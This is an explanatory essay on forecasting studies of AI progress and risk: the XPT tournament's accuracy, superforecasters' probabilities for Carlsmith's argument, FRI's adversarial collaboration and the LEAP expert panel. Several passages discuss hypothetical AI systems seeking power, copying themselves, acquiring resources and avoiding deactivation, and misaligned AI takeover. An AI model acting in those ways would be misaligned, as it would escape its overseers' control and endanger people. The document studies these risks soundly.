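Some of the AI forecasts looked too low within a year. The median superforecaster expected the most expensive AI training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, and the median expert expected about $65 million. A 2023 leak suggested that GPT-4 had already cost $63 million. In *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, FRI wrote that the amount of computing a dollar could buy was also already outside the superforecasters' 90% interval.

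FRI published a fuller assessment in September 2025, when 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. (The larger count probably treats each date on a question separately.) Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results:

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
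|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four, and the experts were closer each time. Not knowing about recent progress only partly excuses the MATH forecasts, because Minerva's jump came at the end of June 2022 and participants could revise their forecasts until 31 October.

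The Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, was the biggest surprise. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Participants had forecast the year in which this would happen, but their answers can be treated as yes-or-no forecasts of whether it would happen by 2025. On the simple scale, where lower is better, the Brier scores are

superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955

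AI experts: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835

Both groups' Brier scores were far worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% earns. The experts' lead seems small by this measure, although they had thought the result 3.7 times as likely as the superforecasters had. A logarithmic score, where higher is better, reflects this more clearly, at −2.45 for the experts and −3.77 for the superforecasters. The difference between 2% and 9% has little effect on the Brier score, but it matters a great deal to anyone preparing for an unlikely event.

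Like the benchmarks in AI Digest's survey, these four results are not independent, so they should not count as four separate wins for the experts.

### Accuracy on all 38 questions

Across all subjects, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations of individual scores, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles. This difference was not statistically significant.

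The experts' advantage on AI disappears in the total partly because they did worse on climate technology:

| | Superforecasters | Experts | Result in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. Their forecasts were more accurate on AI, where progress was unusually fast, but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture, where it was slow. It is therefore hard to say how much of their success on AI came from understanding the technology and how much from a general tendency of specialists to expect fast progress in their own field.

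Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. That would put the typical member of the public at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual participants did not beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that continued the existing trend.

FRI explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change cannot have worked well on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose substantially, so the rule's good average must have come from other subjects. Its success is a reason to start from the recent trend, as the superforecasters' training recommends, but not to expect AI to stop improving.

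Combining the forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing between the groups. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change formula, but none that it beat the trend.

### Does accuracy say anything about extinction?

FRI then asked whether the participants who had been most accurate so far held different views about the long run. It divided participants into quarters by accuracy and compared their forecasts of the risks by 2100, including extinction. The correlations between accuracy and the risk forecasts were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

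This undermines the common argument that the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk should be trusted because they forecast well in general. If short-run skill led people towards a 0.38% chance of extinction, the most accurate participants should have been closer to that figure than the least accurate. It equally undermines the argument that the experts' better forecasts of AI benchmarks support their 3% estimate. Forecasters with excellent records elsewhere also disagree about the risk. Thirteen members and associates of Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, though their question used a different definition and assumed that no earlier catastrophe had occurred.

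But a correlation near zero does not show that there is no connection. Thirty-eight questions, many of which any one person may have skipped, give a rough measure of skill, and a rough measure hides real relationships. Statisticians express this as

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the accuracy scores × reliability of the risk forecasts)

where reliability is the share of the differences between people that is lasting and not due to chance. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the true correlation is 0.3, the accuracy scores have a reliability of 0.25 and the risk forecasts are perfectly reliable. The observed correlation would then be 0.15. With 150 participants it would have to reach about 0.16 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so a moderate relationship could easily go undetected. Including so many superforecasters, whom Tetlock's earlier project had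 already selected for accuracy, probably made it harder still to find one, by narrowing the range of skill.

More questions like these might not help much to show whether the participants worried about AI or the unworried ones were right, because the two groups mostly made similar short-run forecasts. Karger compared the third of participants most concerned about AI with the third least concerned, and found few short-run questions on which their medians were far apart. In 2024, before the scoring, he predicted that the results would be muddled for this reason. The two groups disagreed about whether very capable AI would escape human control and how governments would respond, and a score on MMLU in 2024 has little bearing on either.

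The result therefore gives no reason to treat 0.38% and 3% as equally likely to be right, or to assume that the truth lies between them. People still have to judge the long-run forecasts by the arguments for them. The result also does not change the evidence on AI capabilities, where both groups underestimated progress and the superforecasters did so by more. That error should concern anyone who thinks the risk is low only because powerful AI is far away, but it matters less to someone who expects powerful AI soon and thinks people will control it.

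More questions resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts put the chance at 9% and the superforecasters at 1%, so a yes would favour the experts' forecast by a factor of nine. Both groups thought a no more likely, but it would favour the superforecasters' forecast by a factor of only about 1.09 (0.99/0.91), so FRI would learn almost nothing from it about which group had the better view of AGI.

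## Superforecasters on whether AI could cause catastrophe

The 2022 tournament changed few minds and left unclear why careful forecasters disagreed so much about AI risk. Two studies that finished in May 2023 investigated the disagreement. In one, Good Judgment's superforecasters put a probability on each step of a well-known argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In the other, FRI asked sceptics and worried experts to look together for events that would change their minds. Open Philanthropy paid for both.

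### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument comes from a report by Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that outperform people at important tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what power would gain them. Such a system might try to acquire money or computing power, or to stop people switching it off, because these things help with almost any goal. Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070. The probability given to each premise assumes that all the earlier ones are true.

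| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look worth using | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
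| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |

Multiplying the premises gives

Carlsmith: 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 5.1%

superforecasters: 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.58 × 0.25 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.2%

The superforecasters' overall figure was 1%. The product of their medians for each premise need not match the group's median for the whole argument, because each premise's median may come from a different person.

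The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises, giving them a combined probability of 42% to his 21%. They were less worried about what would happen once people were using dangerous systems. The fifth premise affects the result most. If the superforecasters had given it Carlsmith's 40%, the product of their probabilities would have been 1.7%. They seem to have thought that AI might do enormous damage but that people would probably regain control.

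The sixth premise is partly a moral question, since it depends on how bad a future without human control would be. Carlsmith was less inclined to defer to forecasters on that.

Good Judgment's list of individual forecasts labels some panelists as AI experts and others as non-experts. They first forecast alone, then challenged one another's answers online and updated their own. One AI expert gave two forecasts because "strategic awareness" could mean two things. The panel gave AGI a 40% chance by 2070, half its figure for the first premise. The two are defined differently, but Carlsmith questioned whether the definitions differ enough to explain the gap.

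In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland of Samotsvety raises a more basic objection to the format. He argues that splitting the risk into steps may lead people to underestimate it, because it treats safety as what happens unless several things go wrong. People also hesitate to give very high probabilities, and someone who never goes above 90% on any of six premises cannot reach a total above 53%. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher with a similar objection, put the total at more than 77%. But the format cannot explain why the superforecasters' figure was lower than Carlsmith's, since he used the same six steps.

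Carlsmith moved his estimate only slightly towards the superforecasters'. Most of their written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how far their record on short-term questions applied to 2070. He had also allowed for many thoughtful people considering the risk lower than he did. But he accepted that if higher estimates would have worried him more, lower ones should worry him less. He thought good forecasters might be best at judging how much weight each consideration deserves, which is hard to show in a written review.

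### Eight weeks of argument

FRI's study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree try to agree on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well. Open Philanthropy's staff had recommended many of this group.

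For eight weeks they argued on a private forum and in about 35 moderated video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined such a catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments. At the end, the most worried sceptic's forecast was 2%, still below the 2.4% given by the least worried member of the concerned group.

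Misunderstanding does not seem to have been the main problem. In a survey afterwards, each group listed the other's best arguments, and the lists were close to those the other group gave for its own view. But summarising an argument requires only a fairly basic understanding of it, and some participants still complained that the other group had misunderstood them.

### How to score a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's mind about a larger one. FRI wanted cruxes that would mostly resolve by 2030. Participants and staff suggested about 250, and FRI turned the most promising into 33 questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of these, and about an hour on each of four more detailed questions.

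FRI's first measure, the value of information, is how much a person expects the answer to change their forecast. An event that would transform someone's view but almost certainly won't happen scores low. So does a likely event that would barely matter. If p is a person's present estimate of the risk and q is their estimate after learning the answer, the size of the change is

d(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

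and the value of information is

P(yes) × d(q if yes, p) + P(no) × d(q if no, p)

Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%, thinks a dangerous AI ability has a 35% chance of appearing by 2030, and would raise the risk to 28% if it appeared. To be consistent, they must lower the risk to 15.7% if the ability does not appear, because 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%. With logarithms to base 10, the question of whether the ability will appear by 2030 scores 0.0045. A perfect question, which revealed whether the catastrophe would happen, would score 0.217, so this one scores about 2% of the maximum, which was a good result among the questions FRI tested.

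The second measure, the value of discrimination, is how much two people expect an answer to reduce their disagreement. The best question on this measure was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild". FRI illustrates it with a sceptic and a concerned participant, whom it calls Blake and Yael:

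| | Blake's risk estimate | Yael's risk estimate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave a "yes" a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, which FRI combined into 22.2%. The expected gap is therefore 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points, one point less than before. On FRI's logarithmic measure the disagreement shrinks by 5.35%. (FRI also expresses this as 1.2 points, which is 5.35% of 22.7.)

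A "no" on the METR question would narrow the gap between Blake and Yael, because Yael would worry less, but a "yes" would widen it. They were the median pair on this question, and FRI found no 2030 crux that did much better for a typical pair. Some version of the METR question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant, and no other question was best for more than seven.

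### What would change their minds

These are the median answers to some of the main questions, all with a 2030 deadline. For comparison, the concerned group's median risk estimate at the start was 25% and the sceptics' was 0.1%.

| Event | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Risk if it happens: concerned | Risk if it happens: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the dangerous abilities | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
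| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Two major powers declare war and fight for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| The median superforecaster's estimate of extinction risk reaches 5% | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Top superforecasters give a 90% chance that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 20% | 25% | 0.75% |

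For each group, the most informative question due by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The question about alignment researchers, who work on making AI pursue the goals people intend, scored 2.43% of the maximum for informativeness for the median concerned participant and zero for the median sceptic. It was also the question most likely to widen the disagreement between the groups. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated a change of mind by people they trusted as a sign of new evidence, which is reasonable but doesn't specify what that evidence would be.

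Several popular topics were not useful as cruxes. The median person in each group would not have changed their risk estimate if US economic growth averaged 4% a year, or if the government required companies to test AI before release. Participants also disagreed about what an economic boom would mean for the risk. If world output grew by more than 15% in a year before 2070, ten of the 22 would consider catastrophe more likely and eight less likely, since such growth could be a sign either that AI was dangerously powerful or that people could control it.

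The sceptics' low starting point also limited how much any question could change their forecasts. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because that alone would put the present risk above 0.1%. FRI therefore also scored each question as a percentage of the most that a person could learn. The median sceptic's best question scored 9.5%, and the median concerned participant's scored 5.3%. Those figures are probably too high, because they use each person's best score from more than 30 mostly hurried forecasts, and the best score tends to be one that errors have inflated.

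There is good evidence that the answers were unstable. One question asked about two AI disasters within three years, the second much worse than the first. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk if this happened was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question, but 17% when they spent an hour on a version with the same thresholds. The disasters had gone from raising their estimate of the risk to lowering it. Concerned participants also expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, but several lowered their forecasts during the study because of increased attention from policymakers.

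More informative questions may exist. For *Conditional Trees*, a follow-up published in August 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed experts to generate cruxes. Eight superforecasters found the resulting 2030 questions nine times as informative, on average, as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. Because those popular questions provided very little information, the new ones may still not provide much.

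### Cruxes due in 2030

Most of the questions do not close until 2030, and usually only a "yes" can come earlier. As of November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had not announced results for them in any of its posts on the Effective Altruism Forum. One question is whether AI will be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the Millennium Prize problems, all famous in mathematics. Under FRI's rules, a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers decides whether AI found the key pieces of a solution.

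The sceptics had given this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%, so the group less worried about AI expected more of it here. But neither group considered the question very important, because even a solution to one of the most famous problems in mathematics would change their risk estimates little. The concerned group's median estimate was 20% if AI solved such a problem and 23.75% if it did not, while the sceptics' was 0.12% if it did and 0.1% if it did not.

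Another crux is whether an AI system will be more accurate in 2030 than the median of ten superforecasters on the same 100 questions. The concerned group gave this a 33% chance and the sceptics 19%. Some people think AI has already passed that level, but Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* objects that results from different sets of questions do not prove it. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' work, but the crux requires the kind of direct comparison that Good Judgment is asking for.

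### The long run and worldview

The groups made very different forecasts about some events before 2030, including what METR would find. Even if they had agreed on those, most of their disagreement about 2100 would have remained. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically important kinds of thinking by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

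The sceptics thought people would still have to do some important tasks and that robots would improve more slowly than software. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop such AI but not use it widely, compared with the concerned group's 4%. Many concerned participants thought advanced AI would soon improve itself, and that it could act through people or computer networks without robots.

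FRI also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, in which AI caused extinction, halved the population or made average wellbeing very low:

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of these outcomes by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The sceptics' figures add up to more than 100% because they are medians. Before 2100, the concerned group's figure is about five times the sceptics'. The ratio for existential catastrophe was almost 170 at the end of the study, so the size of the disagreement depends heavily on which outcome is being forecast. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* said the focus on extinction might be misleading. He shared the concerned group's general view but thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than an extremely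 bad outcome. The similar totals for the next thousand years are weaker evidence of agreement, since nobody has shown any skill at forecasting that far ahead.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining disagreement to habits of thought that have little to do with AI. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after a more intelligent species arrived. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that people would survive alongside something much cleverer.

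The same difference affected how they calculated the risk. Sceptics tended to list everything that must go wrong for humanity to die out, then multiply the probabilities, which gave a small chance of extinction. Concerned participants instead listed everything that must go right for humanity to survive, and got a small chance of survival. Lifland made the same point when he objected to Carlsmith's premises. The two groups still disagreed about this after eight weeks of discussion.

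FRI also noticed that the sceptics spent more time on each question and met more deadlines, and wondered whether personality played a part. That is hard to judge from 22 people, especially since most of the sceptics were experienced forecasters. A peer-reviewed version of the study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), appeared in *Risk Analysis*.

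## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, 2025 to 2026

In June 2025 FRI began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which it asks the same people new forecasting questions roughly every month. The panel is due to run for at least three years, whereas FRI's earlier studies each recorded people's opinions over a few months. Starting in the second year, FRI plans to repeat some questions to see who has changed their mind. Open Philanthropy is one of the funders.

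### Who is on the panel

FRI looked for experts whom policymakers would likely consult about AI. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. FRI found the computer scientists mainly through citation counts and highly rated conference papers, and the industry members through their work on leading models or their jobs at well-funded companies. Twelve of the experts had appeared on *TIME* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI.

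The panel also has 60 superforecasters, recruited through Good Judgment, and 1,400 members of the public. Most of the public group had already put a lot of effort into earlier FRI studies, so they are probably more careful than the average survey respondent.

Of the 4,013 people on FRI's lists, 280 (7%) completed a survey, though experts could also recommend colleagues. The response rate was 11% for policy researchers and 3.5% for people in industry. Employees of the top AI companies made up 18% of the original list but 8% of those who answered the first survey. People with ties to effective altruism, which FRI defined broadly enough to include anyone working mainly on AI safety, made up 14% of the list but 28% of respondents.

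FRI corrects for this by giving some people's answers more weight than others', as opinion pollsters do. After weighting, the share from top AI companies rises to 16% and the share with ties to effective altruism falls to 12%. The results hardly change, which suggests that having too many effective altruists on the panel didn't skew them much. This is weaker evidence about the shortage of AI company employees, because weighting only makes the few who answered count for more. The results could still miss a difference in views if the busiest people at those companies, who are less likely to answer, see the future differently from their colleagues.

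Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and superforecasters receive $1,000. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90. The number of experts completing a survey fell by 23% between the first and second, then by only 4% between the second and third.

### Questions that the panel will settle itself

Each wave has five or six questions, with background information and rules for resolving them. When the answer is a number, panelists usually give the values they think the result has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. They also explain their reasoning, and FRI pays prizes for accurate forecasts and for good explanations.

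Some important questions about AI can't be settled by outside evidence, so FRI asks panelists to forecast what the panel itself will say later. In one wave, for example, it asked them to list the cognitive limitations of AI systems. In the next, it took the most common answers and asked what percentage of the panel would agree that each was a serious limitation at the end of 2030. FRI can then score the forecasts against a panel vote held at that time. The method resembles the reciprocal scoring used in the 2022 tournament, but the panelists who vote in 2030 will know much more about how AI developed.

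The same method caused trouble in the first wave. FRI described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, but it rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems. In the "rapid" scenario, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks and develops new cancer cures. The "moderate" scenario lies between them. FRI asked what percentage of panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched reality. The experts' average answers were 23% for rapid and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for moderate.

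Murphy and colleagues first reported these answers as probabilities, saying that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. Readers commenting on *Introducing LEAP*, FRI's launch post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that a forecast of how people will vote is not a probability. Someone who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win.

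A made-up example shows how far apart the answers could be. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, she still expects 10% to choose it. The average share she should expect is

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%

But the most likely result is that 10% choose "rapid", and her own probability of rapid progress is 20%. She could reasonably enter 10%, 20% or 26%. FRI scores the question by squared error, which makes 26% the best answer, but few people would work that out after reading more than three pages of scenarios. At least one superforecaster on the panel later said he had misunderstood the question.

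By about three weeks after publication, FRI had corrected both the white paper and the launch post. Both now say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The new wording matches the question, but some panelists may have thought they were answering a different one, so the figure is still hard to interpret. FRI defended asking about a future vote because the result can be used to score the forecasts, and said its main findings did not depend on this question. It had already dropped another question, about AI in school lessons, because so many people misread it.

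Critics also complained that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress and that panelists had no slower option. One of the white paper's authors replied that panelists who expected even slower progress could still choose the slow scenario as the "best match", and that some panelists thought it had already arrived. In mathematics, AI has since gone well beyond the slow scenario. FRI accepted that it should have told readers that panelists were choosing the closest of three descriptions.

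### What the first three waves found

The first three waves, from summer to autumn 2025, covered general AI progress, science, and the use of AI in society. These are some of the median forecasts:

| Question | Recent value | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| US work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 4.1% | 18% | 10% |
| US ride-hailing trips in self-driving vehicles, 2030 | 0.27% | 20% | 12% |
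| Papers in physics, materials science and medicine that engage with AI, 2030 | 3% | about 30% | about 21% |
| Best score on FrontierMath, 2030 | | 75% | 50% |
| Share of sales of newly approved US drugs that AI discovered, 2040 | | 25% | 15% |

The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of comparisons. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts but expected slightly less progress. Drug discovery was an exception. Superforecasters forecast that AI-discovered drugs would make up 45% of sales in 2040.

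Some forecasts probably depended on the starting values that FRI supplied. FRI told panelists that generative AI assisted 2% of work hours, based on an early version of an economics paper. The paper's later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and FRI now uses the midpoint, 4.1%. Experts might have forecast more than 18% if they had seen the higher figure.

The medians also hide a lot of disagreement. On work hours, a quarter of experts gave a central forecast of 9% or less and another quarter gave 30% or more. FRI separates this disagreement from each person's own uncertainty by fitting a probability curve to everyone's three figures and combining the curves. The spread of the combined curve then has two parts:

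total variance = average variance of the individual curves + variance of their means

Across all questions of this kind, individual experts' uncertainty accounted for 49% of the total and disagreement between experts for 51%. So even experts who admit they are unsure differ a great deal about what is most likely.

The experts' professions explain little of their disagreement. FRI compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers in pairs on each question, and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about 20. The panel gives little support to the idea that economists doubt AI or that company staff believe in it. But it includes so few employees of leading AI companies that a difference between them and everyone else could easily go undetected.

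FRI contrasts the panel with the heads of AI companies, who it says predict human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, for example, said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. But Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who is also on FRI's list, said in August 2025 that AGI might take five to ten years, which is outside FRI's range. FRI's main evidence about general AI progress in this comparison was its 23% figure for the rapid scenario.

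Amodei had said unemployment could reach 10–20% within one to five years. But the median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, less than the 6.8% that past trends would imply.

### Wave 8 on AGI

Later waves covered subjects such as robotics, the economy and international security. In Wave 5, FRI also asked when AI would forecast better than superforecasters, and Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) disputes FRI's summary of the answers. In Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, FRI asked when AGI would arrive.

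It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. Unlike Metaculus's definition, this one requires the system to be good at the work of lawyers, accountants and everyone else with a desk job, but not to assemble a model car. A footnote in FRI's summary describes a stricter test, in which AI must beat the best human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks.

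The question was whether more than half of LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and if so, when. The median expert gave this an 80% chance. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave it an 80% chance, and their median year was 2047.

People could easily misread 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. But that date leaves out the 20% chance that it does not arrive this century. Including that chance gives approximately

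by 2039: 0.80 × 0.25 = 20%

by 2050: 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%

by 2065: 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%

On these figures, the chance reaches 50% in about 2057, though multiplying medians gives only a rough answer. All these dates are much later than Metaculus's November 2030 or the AI Futures Project's forecasts. The definitions explain some of the difference, because LEAP's date would be delayed if AI remained mediocre in even a single occupation.

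Resolving the question also depends on a panel vote that may never take place. FRI has promised at least three years of surveys, but someone would have to keep the panel going, with new members, for it to vote on AGI in 2050. Panelists therefore have almost no financial reason to get this forecast right.

The superforecasters' answer is still a large change from 2022, when those in that year's tournament gave a 20.5% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed. LEAP's superforecasters gave at least 40% under a definition that is probably harder to meet. The two groups are not identical, but superforecasters expected AGI later than AI experts did in 2022 and now expect it at about the same time.

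Wave 8 also repeated a question from Wave 1, so the same people's answers can be compared about nine months apart. The question was how important AI would be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

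| Average expected level by 2040 | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters' answers changed most and ended close to the experts'. In 2025 they most often chose "technology of the decade" as the most likely level, and in 2026 "technology of the century". But the changes in the averages depend on a minority of people. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both years, 74% stayed within one level of their old answer, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. The Forecasting Research Institute found that 58% of experts and 70% of superforecasters expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 42% of the public.

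### Harms and benefits

Wave 9 ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. One question asked whether an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Experts and superforecasters both thought that if such an event happens, there is an even chance it will happen by 2035, which makes the experts' overall probability by that year about 31%. Panelists most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an AI error in critical infrastructure.

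The public therefore worried less than the experts about this kind of disaster, but it was also less likely to expect AI to benefit the country. This may be because the public expects AI to have smaller effects of every kind. People can also dislike what AI does to work or relationships without expecting it to cause deaths.

Wave 9 asked several questions twice, once assuming the slow scenario for 2030 and once assuming the rapid one. Wave 10, in June and July, used the same method to ask about AI's benefits, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes. These are the experts' medians:

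| Outcome | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

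Here, as in the 2022 tournament, a catastrophe means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. The experts think rapid progress makes a catastrophe five times as likely by either 2050 or 2100, and more than twelve times as likely by 2030. The median expert attributes about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow.

The two figures for 2100 are close to the 2.13% and 12% that superforecasters and AI experts gave in 2022. Different expectations about the speed of AI progress can't have been the only reason the 2022 groups disagreed, because they still disagreed about extinction when both assumed AGI by 2070.

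The comparison also does not show how much safer the world would become if governments slowed AI down. A world with rapid AI progress may differ in other ways, such as weaker regulation or fiercer competition between countries, and panelists may have taken those differences into account. FRI says only that the questions partly isolate the effect of speed.

The forecasts of benefits are surprisingly modest, given that the rapid scenario assumes AI that can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030. Under that scenario, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050, up from about 2% now. Growth in developing economies would stay near 6%, while Amodei has suggested 20% as an ideal. Average life satisfaction worldwide, now 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 10, would rise only to about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040 in most of the forecasts. Panelists noted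 that neither the 2008 financial crisis nor the COVID-19 pandemic had changed it much.

In Wave 9, experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The order clearly did not count under the question's rules, because Anthropic had already released both models, but a reader who saw only the headline question might think it did.

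### Forecasts that AI progress overtook

The panel is young, and most of its questions have not resolved. Several forecasts of AI capabilities already look too low, however.

Wave 4, in November and December 2025, was about AI research. The median expert expected the best score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

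That is five years' expected progress within weeks, but the test had only 15 problems. A reader pointed out that when FRI asked the question, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' forecast for 2026 was equivalent to about two problems, so they were wrong by only three. Still, FRI says the final result cannot now be below 33%, and the panel had four more years of progress to allow for.

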